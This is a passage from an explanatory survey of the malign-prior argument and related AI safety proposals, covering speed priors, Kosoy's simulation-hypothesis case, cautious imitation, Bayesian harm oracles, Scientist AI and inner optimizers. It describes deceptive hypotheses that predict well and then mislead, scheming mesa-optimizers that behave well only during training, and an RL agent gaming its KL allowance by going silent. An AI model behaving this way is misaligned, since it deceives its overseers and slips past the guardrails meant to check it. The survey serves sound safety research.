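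Practical models do worse against the agents under the speed prior. The top of Xu's range for the agents' universe and channel is 8,000 bits, and a running time of 10^100 steps adds 332, for a total of 8,332 bits. A fast statistical model with a megabyte of parameters takes about 8 million. If both predicted the data equally well, the speed prior would strongly favour the agents. The logarithmic penalty on running time is thus a weak defence, and a real user would depend on the cut-off that any computation of the prior needs.

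A harsher penalty on computation might do more. Michael Cohen has proposed an AI whose prior penalizes each model of the world for the computation it uses, with a parameter that sets the penalty's severity. Cohen argued that the agents in a simulated world have to run some method of prediction, which would run faster directly on the machine. Cohen was 97% confident that running it inside the simulation would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that a universe with evolved life would be egregiously slow.

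Wei Dai answered that the most dangerous rival might be an AI written directly into the program rather than a civilization. Such an AI would run at full speed and keep improving its methods. Another participant suggested that a bug in a simulated physics could let the agents inside it run their own code on the underlying machine with no slowdown, though this would work only on some universal machines. Cohen replied that a program that already contains an AI is faster but longer than one that simulates a simple universe in which agents evolve. Once it contains everything needed to predict well and then mislead, it is also longer than a program that only predicts well.

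This is a good argument about the two extremes, but a program somewhere between them might still win, and neither side had a way to calculate the trade-off. It is also hard to choose how severe the penalty should be. A penalty that is too harsh makes the AI prefer models that guess at random, while one that is too mild may let a malign model through. Dai saw no safe way to find the right setting by trial and error.

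Hard time limits leave a similar gap. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a defender of cut-off induction relied on its regret bound. A critic replied that exact physics does not fit within the limits, so the winning programs would be whatever a brute-force search happened to find. One of them might be a more efficient induction method with goals of its own. The defender thought this unlikely, because a general method that finds and runs a specific predictor is almost always longer than the predictor itself. The critic disagreed, since a description of a fairly complex world can easily be longer than a description of a learning method. The critic was right about the bound, because a program that predicts very well can stay within it and choose when to make its few errors. The danger here is a learned program that pursues goals, which requires no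 simulated universe. Hubinger has argued that even a fast program may find and run slower ones.

### Kosoy's case that bounded systems are also at risk

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy attributes the problem to three conditions: a preference for simple explanations, Cartesian hypotheses, and enough reasoning power to estimate what would-be simulators are like. A speed prior or a neural network could meet all three, so Kosoy thinks that focusing on running time misses the source of the problem.

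Kosoy illustrates this with a story in which seven wizards summon a being of great intelligence to save their world. The being has no memories but wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon works out the laws of the world and finds that they have a simple explanation, but it cannot explain why it is the summoned being rather than a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. It reasons that many simple universes contain civilizations that would want to simulate a world like this one from the summoned being's point of view, because that being's decisions matter. This simulation hypothesis does not help explain the laws of the world, but it explains the being's position very well. So the being concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to do what they want.

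*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* calls the study of such civilizations metacosmology. It covers which of them are likely to exist, how they develop and what resources they have, and combines these into a distribution over simulation hypotheses. The being in the story reasons about the general features of these civilizations without running any of them, much as an economist can reason about firms without simulating every employee.

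Kosoy answered the objection from limited computation in a reply to Christiano, who had remarked that a predictor makes poor use of its resources if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself. Kosoy said the predictor would infer what the attackers would do without running them, so it need not waste resources. Kosoy thus rejects an assumption shared by nostalgebraist's objection and the speed-prior remedy, that an attack succeeds only if the predictor runs the attackers' program. If neither side simulates the other, the slowdown from nested simulations does not arise.

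The size of the attackers' advantage comes from the instructions for locating the observer, which Kosoy calls bridge rules. Kosoy told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that attackers could write the simulated data into something easy to describe in their own physics, like the spins of electrons. If this saved 100 bits, it would multiply the AI's odds of being in the simulation rather than the real world by 2^100.

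Bridge rules also distort other judgements. If someone throws a towel over its camera, a Cartesian AI might take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all the pixels go black, because "all pixels are black" takes few bits to specify in terms of its inputs. A physicist would find this law absurdly contrived, since nothing in physics singles out that camera or towel.

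Once the AI believes it is in a simulation, the simulators can choose its predictions. A false prediction would eventually expose them, but one may be enough to achieve their goal. They could make the AI predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a different AI, and something terrible if it does not. By the time the prediction fails, the original AI no longer exists. Filan added that simulators could make the AI expect disaster if it departs at all from a policy they choose, much as Leike and Hutter's rigged prior does with AIXI. Kosoy thought that restricting the AI to forecasts would not help, because the simulators could choose forecasts that lead people to do something irreversible.

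Kosoy proposes removing the bridge rules. Kosoy's "physicalist" agent holds hypotheses about the world as seen from outside. It knows its own source code, looks for places in the hypothetical world where that code is running, and expects to receive the inputs that the code receives there. Kosoy conjectures that different physicalist agents in the same world would come to agree, so an AI could not conclude that it was in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, concluded the opposite.

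The remedy may not work, because a Cartesian AI might learn to reason as a physicalist by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent. That agent could have goals of its own, in which case the AI would have replaced one malign hypothesis with another.

Kosoy's case is informal. The review acknowledges that a formal analysis is hard because a bounded AI cannot simulate the universes it reasons about, so the true hypothesis is not among those it can work with exactly. It is also unclear how many real systems meet the second condition. Demski and Garrabrant find that current theories of rational agency consistently assume a boundary between agent and world, but a trained system may not use the same hypotheses as a theory. For example, a network that predicts the next camera reading from earlier ones may contain no model of physics in which it would have to locate a camera. The condition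 seems more likely to hold for a system that explicitly compares hypotheses about which possible world it is in and weights them by their length.

### Replies from human reasoning and from decision theory

People can reason and like simple explanations, yet simulation arguments rarely move them to act. One reply to Kosoy's review made this point by saying that no argument about other universes would persuade the commenter to stab a family member. What is in front of people motivates them much more strongly than abstractions do, so the summoned being would probably want to help the wizard it could see. If this conflicted with an abstract wish to serve its "true summoner", a well-designed AI could stop and ask, or keep looking for a plan that satisfied both motives.

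Kosoy objected that people do act against strong intuitions when they believe it is for someone's good. Surgeons cut patients open, and some people have overridden their intuitions because they expected heaven or hell to follow. An AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act, but one that tolerated small conflicts could also fail, because the malign hypotheses might have almost all the probability. Christiano suggested that such safeguards work only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones, meaning it has at least about a billionth of their probability.

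The commenter then asked why, if a good general reasoner would believe the attackers, Kosoy did not believe them. Kosoy answered that the argument depends on who is considering it. Simulators have little reason to target a milkmaid, so she has little reason to suspect them, but they would choose to target a uniquely powerful AI. This answer weakens the comparison between an AI and a human. But the commenter also doubted whether metacosmology is a sensible way to form beliefs at all, and an AI could share that doubt. An AI that kept even a modest amount of it would never reach odds of 2^100 to 1. Whether an AI would keep such doubt depends on how it learns to reason, and a Solomonoff inductor cannot represent it.

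Others place the error in the AI's decisions rather than its beliefs. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an AI should refuse to do what simulators want, since they would simulate it only if it were going to comply. The objection there was that the AI needs a model of its situation before it can apply any such policy, and that model comes from the prior. To the AI, a malign hypothesis looks like a belief about the world, not an attack. The AI could avoid some of this by acting as if it is outside any simulation, but it has to know what it values first. If it is still learning its values from people, simulators could supply false people for it to learn from.

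Xu mentions a further possibility, based on symmetry. If people everywhere realize that the prior is unsafe, nobody will use it for important decisions, so nobody will spend resources on manipulating it. In the discussion of their own objection, nostalgebraist suggested that everyone might even use the prior safely, because agents who manipulate others must expect others like them to do the same. Both are arguments against the premise that the agents would want to manipulate the prior. They fail if some universe has so much computing power that its inhabitants start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discover the idea, before they have thought about the danger.

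### Whether it matters in practice

Several people accept some form of the argument for idealized induction but doubt that it matters in practice. *Malign Prior Arguments*, abramdemski's index of the debate, last updated in February 2026, lists a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner titled *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* One participant in the discussion with nostalgebraist reached the same view by considering how people build AI. According to this participant, the argument requires a component that guesses which universe it is in and a larger system that acts on the guess without examining it. The participant objected that nobody is training AI systems that way, and that a capable system could notice that a hypothesis contained manipulators and discount it.

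Wyeth guesses, for a different reason, that the universal prior is not malign in practice. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* notes that any robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument "may or may not apply", but Wyeth's main doubts are about the long list of conditions that Adversaria would have to meet. Wyeth compares the argument to telling a Cartesian dualist that they were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so a thinking creator must have wanted them to exist and may punish them for disobedience. Solomonoff induction gives this reasoning more weight than we would, because it assigns a low probability to running inside a robot.

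Kosoy would not rely on any of these doubts for a system much more intelligent than people. A safeguard that works only because the AI cannot do metacosmology stops working once it can, and people might not notice when that happens. Kosoy has suggested that people could use their own knowledge of metacosmology to design an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but expects this to be very difficult. The research could also be dangerous, since anyone who learned enough about potential simulators would need to commit in advance to ignoring their threats.

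## Safety guarantees that assume the truth is among the hypotheses

Idealized induction has a regret bound that limits the total error a predictor can ever make, and several proposals for safe AI rely on related theorems. All of these proposals have to deal with hypotheses that predict well for a long time and then mislead the user.

### What an error bound allows

Suppose the intended program is 1,000 bits long, and a rival of 990 bits makes the same predictions until a chosen moment, when it predicts something false. The rival can be shorter if, like the malign programs in Christiano's argument, it does not have to specify the switch. It has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the intended program, and this ratio stays the same while the two agree, however much data arrives. At the chosen moment, a mixture of the two gives the truth a probability of 1/1,025. That error adds about 10 bits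 of log loss, and the data then eliminate the rival. The regret bound of 1,000 bits allows a hundred errors of this size.

If the rival were 1,010 bits long, the mixture would give the truth a probability of 99.9%, and the rival's error would add only about 0.001 bits of loss. The bound is 1,000 bits in both cases, so the user can't tell from it which one applies.

In the comments under Wyeth's 2025 post, the defender and the critic of cut-off induction disagreed about whether its bound excludes such programs. The critic noted that a program with its own goals could, besides timing its errors, make false predictions about actions the user is unlikely to take, which no data would ever test. The critic would pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound could exclude such programs. The example shows that the bound alone can't exclude them. The defender also conceded that the bound assumes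 programs can only output predictions, whereas a real program might try to trick the hardware it runs on.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an AI that asks a person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. The AI learns to imitate a human demonstrator in a world that never restarts, so a mistake can be permanent. Its hypotheses are policies, which give the probability of each action after any history. At each step, the AI does the following:

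1. It ranks the policies by posterior weight, learning only from actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It forms a top set. A policy belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

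If one policy gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the AI takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. It asks for help the other 30% of the time.

Suppose the 990-bit rival assigns probability 1 to the demonstrator taking a harmful action at the chosen moment, while the intended program assigns probability 1 to a safe one. The intended program is in the top set only if α is at most 1/1,025. In that case, the lowest probability for each action is 0, so the AI asks the demonstrator, whose choice eliminates the rival before it causes any harm. If α is 0.01, the top set contains only the rival, and the AI takes the harmful action.

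Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that this policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it stays there, the AI's own choices never give an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Requests for help raise this limit by a factor of at most 1 plus the probability of asking. They also prove that events unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the AI acts, provided the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

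Requests for help also become rarer. If q is the probability of asking at a given step and there are |A| possible actions, then

expected sum of q³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

For a 1,000-bit policy, w is 2^(−1000). With two possible actions and α set to allow a 1% chance of failure, the right-hand side of the bound is about 10^1212, so the AI could ask at every step for longer than any machine could run and still satisfy the bound.

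The AI did much better in a toy test, where it imitated a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients. It had about half a million hypotheses, including the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the AI asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest improving the bound by letting the demonstrator act alone for an initial period and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This would usually give the true policy much more weight, unless most policies behave almost identically during that period. The remedy helps least against hypotheses designed to match the true policy during that period and give misleading predictions only later.

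The guarantees also require the true policy to be among the hypotheses. Otherwise, all the leading policies might agree on a wrong action, and the AI would not ask the demonstrator for help. For example, the demonstrator might stop a machine on smelling smoke, while every hypothesis bases its predictions only on camera images. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that the AI would still be safe if the best available approximation rarely caused bad events, but they do not prove it.

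### Optimizing against a predictor of human behaviour

Hypotheses that change their predictions later can be dangerous even if none contains an agent. Developers of language models commonly train a base model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn more reward. To keep the trained model's behaviour familiar, they penalize its KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how much evidence the trained model's actions give, on average, that they came from it rather than from the base model.

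Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this penalty can be a weak constraint when the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Take any hypothesis about how these people behave and any event that has not happened yet. Another hypothesis makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts whatever actions earn nearly the maximum reward. Its program is longer by at most

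Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits.

Here U is the reward function, E is the event, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a policy. The number c is the target reward multiplied by the base model's probability for the history so far.

Both hypotheses fit the data from before the event equally well, so the altered one keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. By dominance, an agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward stays within about Δ bits of the base model, however long it runs. If Δ is 50, a total allowance of 50 bits permits this behaviour, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. More data help very little, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

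Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total allowance of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Switching to silence used up much of the allowance, but staying silent used little more of it. An agent with 10 nats did the same less consistently. A 10-nat allowance permits behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are even that common in the training data. Another language model, used to compare transcripts, rated the base model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

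The experiment shows that an optimizer can exploit simple behaviour that a predictor has not ruled out. Cohen and colleagues say their systems were too weak to test the full theory, and no agent in the experiment was shown waiting for a new event.

Their remedy is to measure KL divergence from the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any policy in the top set. If the true policy is in that set, these probabilities are never higher than the true ones, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the real demonstrator. This guarantee again requires realizability. Sometimes no policy will be close enough to the cautious imitator, and the agent then has to stop or ask for help.

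### A Bayesian oracle that estimates harm

A similar method can judge actions that another AI proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of the candidate theories of the world is true, though we don't know which. The highest estimate of harm among the theories is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate, whereas a majority vote could miss a danger that only the true theory predicts.

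Suppose the 990-bit rival predicts that an action is harmless, while the intended program predicts certain harm. Their posterior-weighted average risk is about 0.1%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with an average risk above 1% would allow it. If the top set includes the intended program, the highest estimate in the set is 100%, and a guardrail that uses that estimate would block the action.

The main theorem allows the source of the data to change over time. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

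true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any theory in the top set gives.

The proof depends on the true theory keeping some of its weight. The reciprocal of that weight does not rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. The argument does not apply if the true theory has no prior weight.

If the observations are independent samples from one fixed source, a false theory cannot predict correctly at first and diverge later. The posterior then converges to the true theory, and after enough data, checking the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm is sufficient. The theorem gives no general figure for how much data is enough.

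A small α makes the guardrail cautious, but it also admits theories that exaggerate danger. Adding a prediction that the next action will cause disaster may lengthen a good theory by only a few bits. If the guardrail blocks the action, the system never collects the evidence that would refute the altered theory.

Bengio and colleagues observed this trade-off in a simulated gambling game with ten options, where too high a reward caused an explosion. The guardrail considered about a thousand possible reward rules, including the true one. When α was very small, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected little, and explosions were frequent. Users would have to choose α without knowing the prior weight of the true theory.

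### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. It would generate theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, including whether another AI's plan is dangerous. Its training objective would have a single best solution, so more computation should bring the system closer to the right conditional probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also expect its prior to favour honest theories without hidden agendas. The malign prior argument is a reason to doubt this, because a short program can contain agents who develop an agenda that is not written into the program.

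*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal more formally. The training data distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

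Their main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. If R were 10^(−12) and C were 1,000, that would be one in a billion. The proof only adds up the groups, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are actually small.

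Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor monitoring a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this only as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. One internal rule, such as "underestimate the risk whenever this helps the plan", could produce all the errors together. The argument therefore depends on how often such a rule appears at initialization or during training.

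They argue that C should be small too, because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. But they have no direct way to calculate either number. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it.

The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior's estimate of harm, not by the true probability of harm. In the example with the 990-bit rival, the exact posterior favours the rival by 1,024 to 1. A predictor that matched this posterior would repeat the rival's false prediction, but it would not count as dangerous under the theorem if the posterior's estimate of the resulting harm were zero.

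The theorem holds without realizability, the assumption that at least one hypothesis is exactly right, but connecting the posterior to the real world requires it. Bengio and colleagues make this assumption and defend it by allowing hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics or code. They still leave open whether a finite dataset would be enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

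### Approximate posteriors and missing hypotheses

The cautious imitator and the oracle both compare hypotheses from a list that includes the true one. A trained neural network provides no such list. Developers could train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In their reinforcement learning work, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this method where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

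An approximation can be accurate on average and still make large errors. An extra loss of 0.001 bits per prediction adds up to 1,000 bits over a million predictions, which is enough for a hundred 10-bit errors. Bengio and colleagues assume in the 2026 paper that large errors become rare among the questions people ask in practice. But if one answer in a million is badly wrong, a system that gives a billion answers makes a thousand such errors. An agent trying to get past a guardrail would look for them, much as the silent teacher found a weakness in its base model. Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high, though both depend on recognizing where the approximation is poor.

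If no hypothesis is exactly right and the data are independent samples, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as Bengio and colleagues note in their work on the oracle. However, closeness here means predictive accuracy, which can have little to do with safety. Suppose each observation includes a fair coin toss and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Theory A gets the risk of disaster right but gives heads a probability of 51%, while theory B gets the coin right but puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Compared with the true probabilities, A loses about 0.00029 bits per observation and B only about 0.0000085. After 100,000 observations, B is ahead by about 28 bits on average, which is odds of more than 200 million to 1 in its favor. A guardrail that eventually dropped A would underestimate the risk of disaster by a factor of 1,000.

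Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds would not require a single hypothesis that describes everything correctly.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced a theory of this kind, called infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. In the theory's simplest form, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can be definite about part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent evaluates each plan by its worst expected result over the distributions in the set.

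The advantage is clear in sequences where an adversary chooses every other bit and each remaining bit repeats the one before it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the repeats and leave the adversary's bits unconstrained. Suppose an agent can bet $1 on any bit at even odds or decline. In the worst case, it would lose every bet on the adversary's bits, so it declines those bets. It wins $1 on every repeat, which guarantees an average of 50 cents per bit. The agent needs no model of the adversary, even if the adversary's rule is uncomputable.

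With several hypotheses, the aim is for the agent to do at least as well in the long run as the best worst-case plan for any hypothesis that is true of its world. This weakens realizability, because some hypothesis has to be true but none has to be complete. But the guarantee is only as useful as the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis places no limits on a particular danger, the worst case may be so bad under every plan that it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Proofs that the agent will learn also need conditions that rule out irreversible mistakes before it has learned enough.

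A partial hypothesis can still agree with all the data until a chosen moment and then mislead the agent, and a prior can give it 1,024 times the weight of a better hypothesis. The agent considers the worst case within each hypothesis but weights the hypotheses by their probabilities, so the misleading one can control the agent's decision. Kosoy's remedy for malign hypotheses, the physicalist agent, extends infra-Bayesianism.

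## Inner optimizers and penalties on running time

A trained neural network does not contain a weighted list of hypotheses, so no malign hypothesis can take control of it by outweighing the others. Training could still produce a network that works towards a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and others call it an inner optimizer. Some of the paper's reasons for expecting inner optimizers resemble the malign prior argument, because they also involve short programs that do a lot of computation. Several researchers have therefore asked whether a penalty on computation would remove the problem.

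### What counts as an inner optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that do well on the training objective. If the trained network also searches in this way, it is an inner optimizer with its own objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the network's, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

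*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns reward for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, the agent earns the same reward whether its objective is "reach a door" or "reach something red". In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

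Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching for a design that would do this. Describing the cap as pursuing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap would tell us nothing useful. Similarly, a network can act as if it had a goal because it has learned many separate rules that happen to serve that goal. In unfamiliar situations the rules may no longer combine to serve it, whereas a search can find new ways to meet the same objective.

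Inner optimizers also differ from malign hypotheses, which contain an agent that intends to mislead the user. An inner optimizer may have a harmless objective, know nothing about any user and plan no further than the current maze. The two overlap if an inner optimizer is scheming, meaning that it does well in training in order to pursue something else later.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. Hubinger told Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

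### Why compression favours search

The compression argument has four steps:

1. Some tasks need different responses in a very large number of situations.
2. A table of all the responses would be very long.
3. A program that searches for each response when it is needed can be much shorter.
4. Training favours compact solutions, so it tends to find the search program.

Suppose the route through a maze passes 10,000 junctions, each with two exits. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can find a route through any maze might take 2,000. A training process that picked the shortest successful program would pick the search program, even if this were the only maze used in training.

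The first three steps are about the task and the lengths of programs, and only the fourth is about training. In the maze example, the fourth step requires simplicity bias. A modern network could easily store 10,000 bits, so without a bias toward shorter programs, training would not push the network to replace the list with a search.

In other cases, limited capacity is enough to rule out the table. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network with 1.29 million parameters trained on 900,000 levels of a puzzle game. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the network can hold at most about 41 million bits. If solutions average 50 moves at 2 bits each, a plain list of the solutions to every level takes 90 million bits, so it does not fit.

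But limited capacity rules out only the table. A compact set of rules of thumb might also fit and do nearly as well. To conclude that training will find a search instead, we need either a simplicity bias that favours the search or a reason to think that the search performs better. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. When they wrote, the best chess and Go programs combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-written search.

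They also give an argument from limited training, which does not use program length. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose training supplies P bits and the network will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself in each situation uses up f(x) of the P bits. Training spreads the rest over the N situations, so the total for each situation is

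(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P is 1,000,000 and f(x) is 100x², the best value of x with 1,000 situations is 5, so the network's own search supplies only 5 of about 1,000 bits per situation. With 10,000 situations, it supplies 50 of 125. With 100,000, it is best to devote all of the training to the search, which then supplies 100 bits per situation, compared with 10 from training without a search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its least realistic assumption is that the situations have nothing in common, since a rule that helps in half of them would make ordinary training much more productive. The model also assumes that training can find the search procedure. Most training methods change a network in small steps that each improve its performance, and a partial search procedure may be useless. The ideal reasoner avoids this difficulty because it considers every program from the start.

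### The cost of searching

Search takes less memory than a stored list of responses but more time, so a tight limit on memory favours search and a tight limit on time favours stored responses. A stored list gives the next turn in the maze immediately, while a search may have to explore a million squares first. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it answers, but a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, can spread a search over several steps.

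Hubinger and colleagues accordingly expect a penalty on description length to favour inner optimizers and a penalty on time to disfavour them. They offer the speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Each gate operates only once, so size measures total computation, while depth measures how long the computation takes if gates can work in parallel.

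In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) had already asked whether the smallest circuit for a problem could contain an agent that predicts well only for its own reasons. Christiano blamed the malign prior problem on "too much compute" and suspected that selecting purely for efficiency would avoid it. Suppose a circuit contains an agent that considers whether to predict well and concludes that it should, because only good predictors survive. We could remove the gates that consider the question and hard-code the answer "yes", which would give a smaller circuit that could never decide to predict badly.

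This is hard to turn into a proof, partly because nobody has a precise definition of such an agent. The agent's reasoning could also be scrambled throughout the circuit, as in an encrypted program, so that no efficient procedure could find the gates to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof could not rely on constructing it efficiently.

Even if Christiano's suspicion is correct, it applies only to circuits that reason about whether to do their task. A circuit that searches mazes for red objects does not reason about this. If recognizing red takes fewer gates than recognizing doors, the smallest circuit will have the wrong objective.

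*Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) made a related argument that these agents would get little weight under a speed prior. One critic challenged its model of search with an example from algebra. Brute force takes exponential time to solve a system of linear equations, but Gaussian elimination takes polynomial time and has a short program. With 100 unknowns that are each 0 or 1, brute force may have to try about 10^30 combinations, while elimination takes about a million steps. A capable problem-solver can therefore be both short and fast. The critic conceded that the argument is more plausible if intelligence requires solving problems that have no such shortcut.

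### Hubinger's construction

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit for a task can behave deceptively, because it may work by finding and running some other program. The construction goes as follows:

1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches a required average score on the set works by searching for a good policy for the current task and then running it.
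2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.
3. Combine the tasks into one. The combined task starts by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then continues exactly as that task would, with the same actions and rewards.
4. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the set. The smallest circuit that reaches the required score is therefore the same for both.
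5. When the problematic task comes up, this circuit runs the deceptive policy. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The second assumption is plausible because the quickest search does not usually find the quickest policy. Suppose one policy for a task takes 20 bits to write and a million steps to run, while another takes 60 bits and 1,000 steps. A brute-force search that runs every 20-bit policy for a million steps takes about 10^12 steps, while one that runs every 60-bit policy for 1,000 steps takes about 10^21. A circuit that finds a policy and then runs it is therefore much smaller if it searches for the slow one. The penalty on computation applies to the search and the policy together, so it can favour a policy that is simple and slow. Hubinger thinks the simplest policies for complex tasks are likely to be deceptive.

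Readers mostly objected to the first assumption. One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would search at all. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write an image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit could have the right policy built in. If minimizing size removes needless reasoning about deception, it should also replace a search with its result.

Hubinger replied that every stored policy adds gates to the circuit, so with enough tasks, storing policies takes more gates than a general search. If each policy takes a million gates and a general search takes a trillion, storing policies takes fewer gates until there are a million tasks. Hubinger's example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where a table of answers would be enormous but a standard method that repeatedly steps downhill works for every such function. The commenter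 accepted that a table would eventually need more gates than a search, but still expected good rules of thumb to do better than a general search. As with the compression argument, limiting size rules out the table but does not show that a search will replace it.

Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive too. The converse is trivial, since a set can contain just one task, so the proof shows that two open questions are equivalent without answering either. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general and said the details about search were there to make its assumptions plausible.

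The construction does not show that such a task exists, that training would find the smallest circuit, or that penalties on computation are useless. Hubinger concludes only that a penalty cannot be the whole solution. For a penalty to work, the circuit's own search would have to apply the same penalty to the policies it considers, and nobody has shown how to ensure this.

### Penalizing length and time together

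An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), argues that a suitable mixture of the two penalties would favour honest systems. It compares three designs for an inner optimizer:

| Design | What it stores | What it does in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close proxy for the training objective | Pursues the proxy |
| Fast deceptive | The proxy, a different objective, and a test for whether training is over | Runs the test, then pursues the proxy during training |
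| Simple deceptive | Only a very simple objective of its own | Works out that it should satisfy the training process, works out how, and then does so |

The fast deceptive design is both longer and slower than the honest one, so any mixture of penalties on length and running time disfavours it. The simple deceptive design is shorter than the honest one because it does not store the proxy, but it takes extra time to work out the training objective in every episode. Whether the penalties favour it over the honest design depends on how heavily they weight running time relative to length.

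Suppose the honest design's proxy takes 1,000 more bits to store than the deceptive design's simple objective, but the deceptive design needs two billion steps to work out the training objective. If the penalty is one bit per million steps, the deceptive design is 1,000 bits shorter but incurs a 2,000-bit penalty, so the honest design scores better. Under the S_Kt speed prior, the penalty is one bit per doubling of running time, so the honest design would score better only if the deceptive one took more than 2^1000 times as long. The argument therefore needs a far harsher penalty than that speed prior's.

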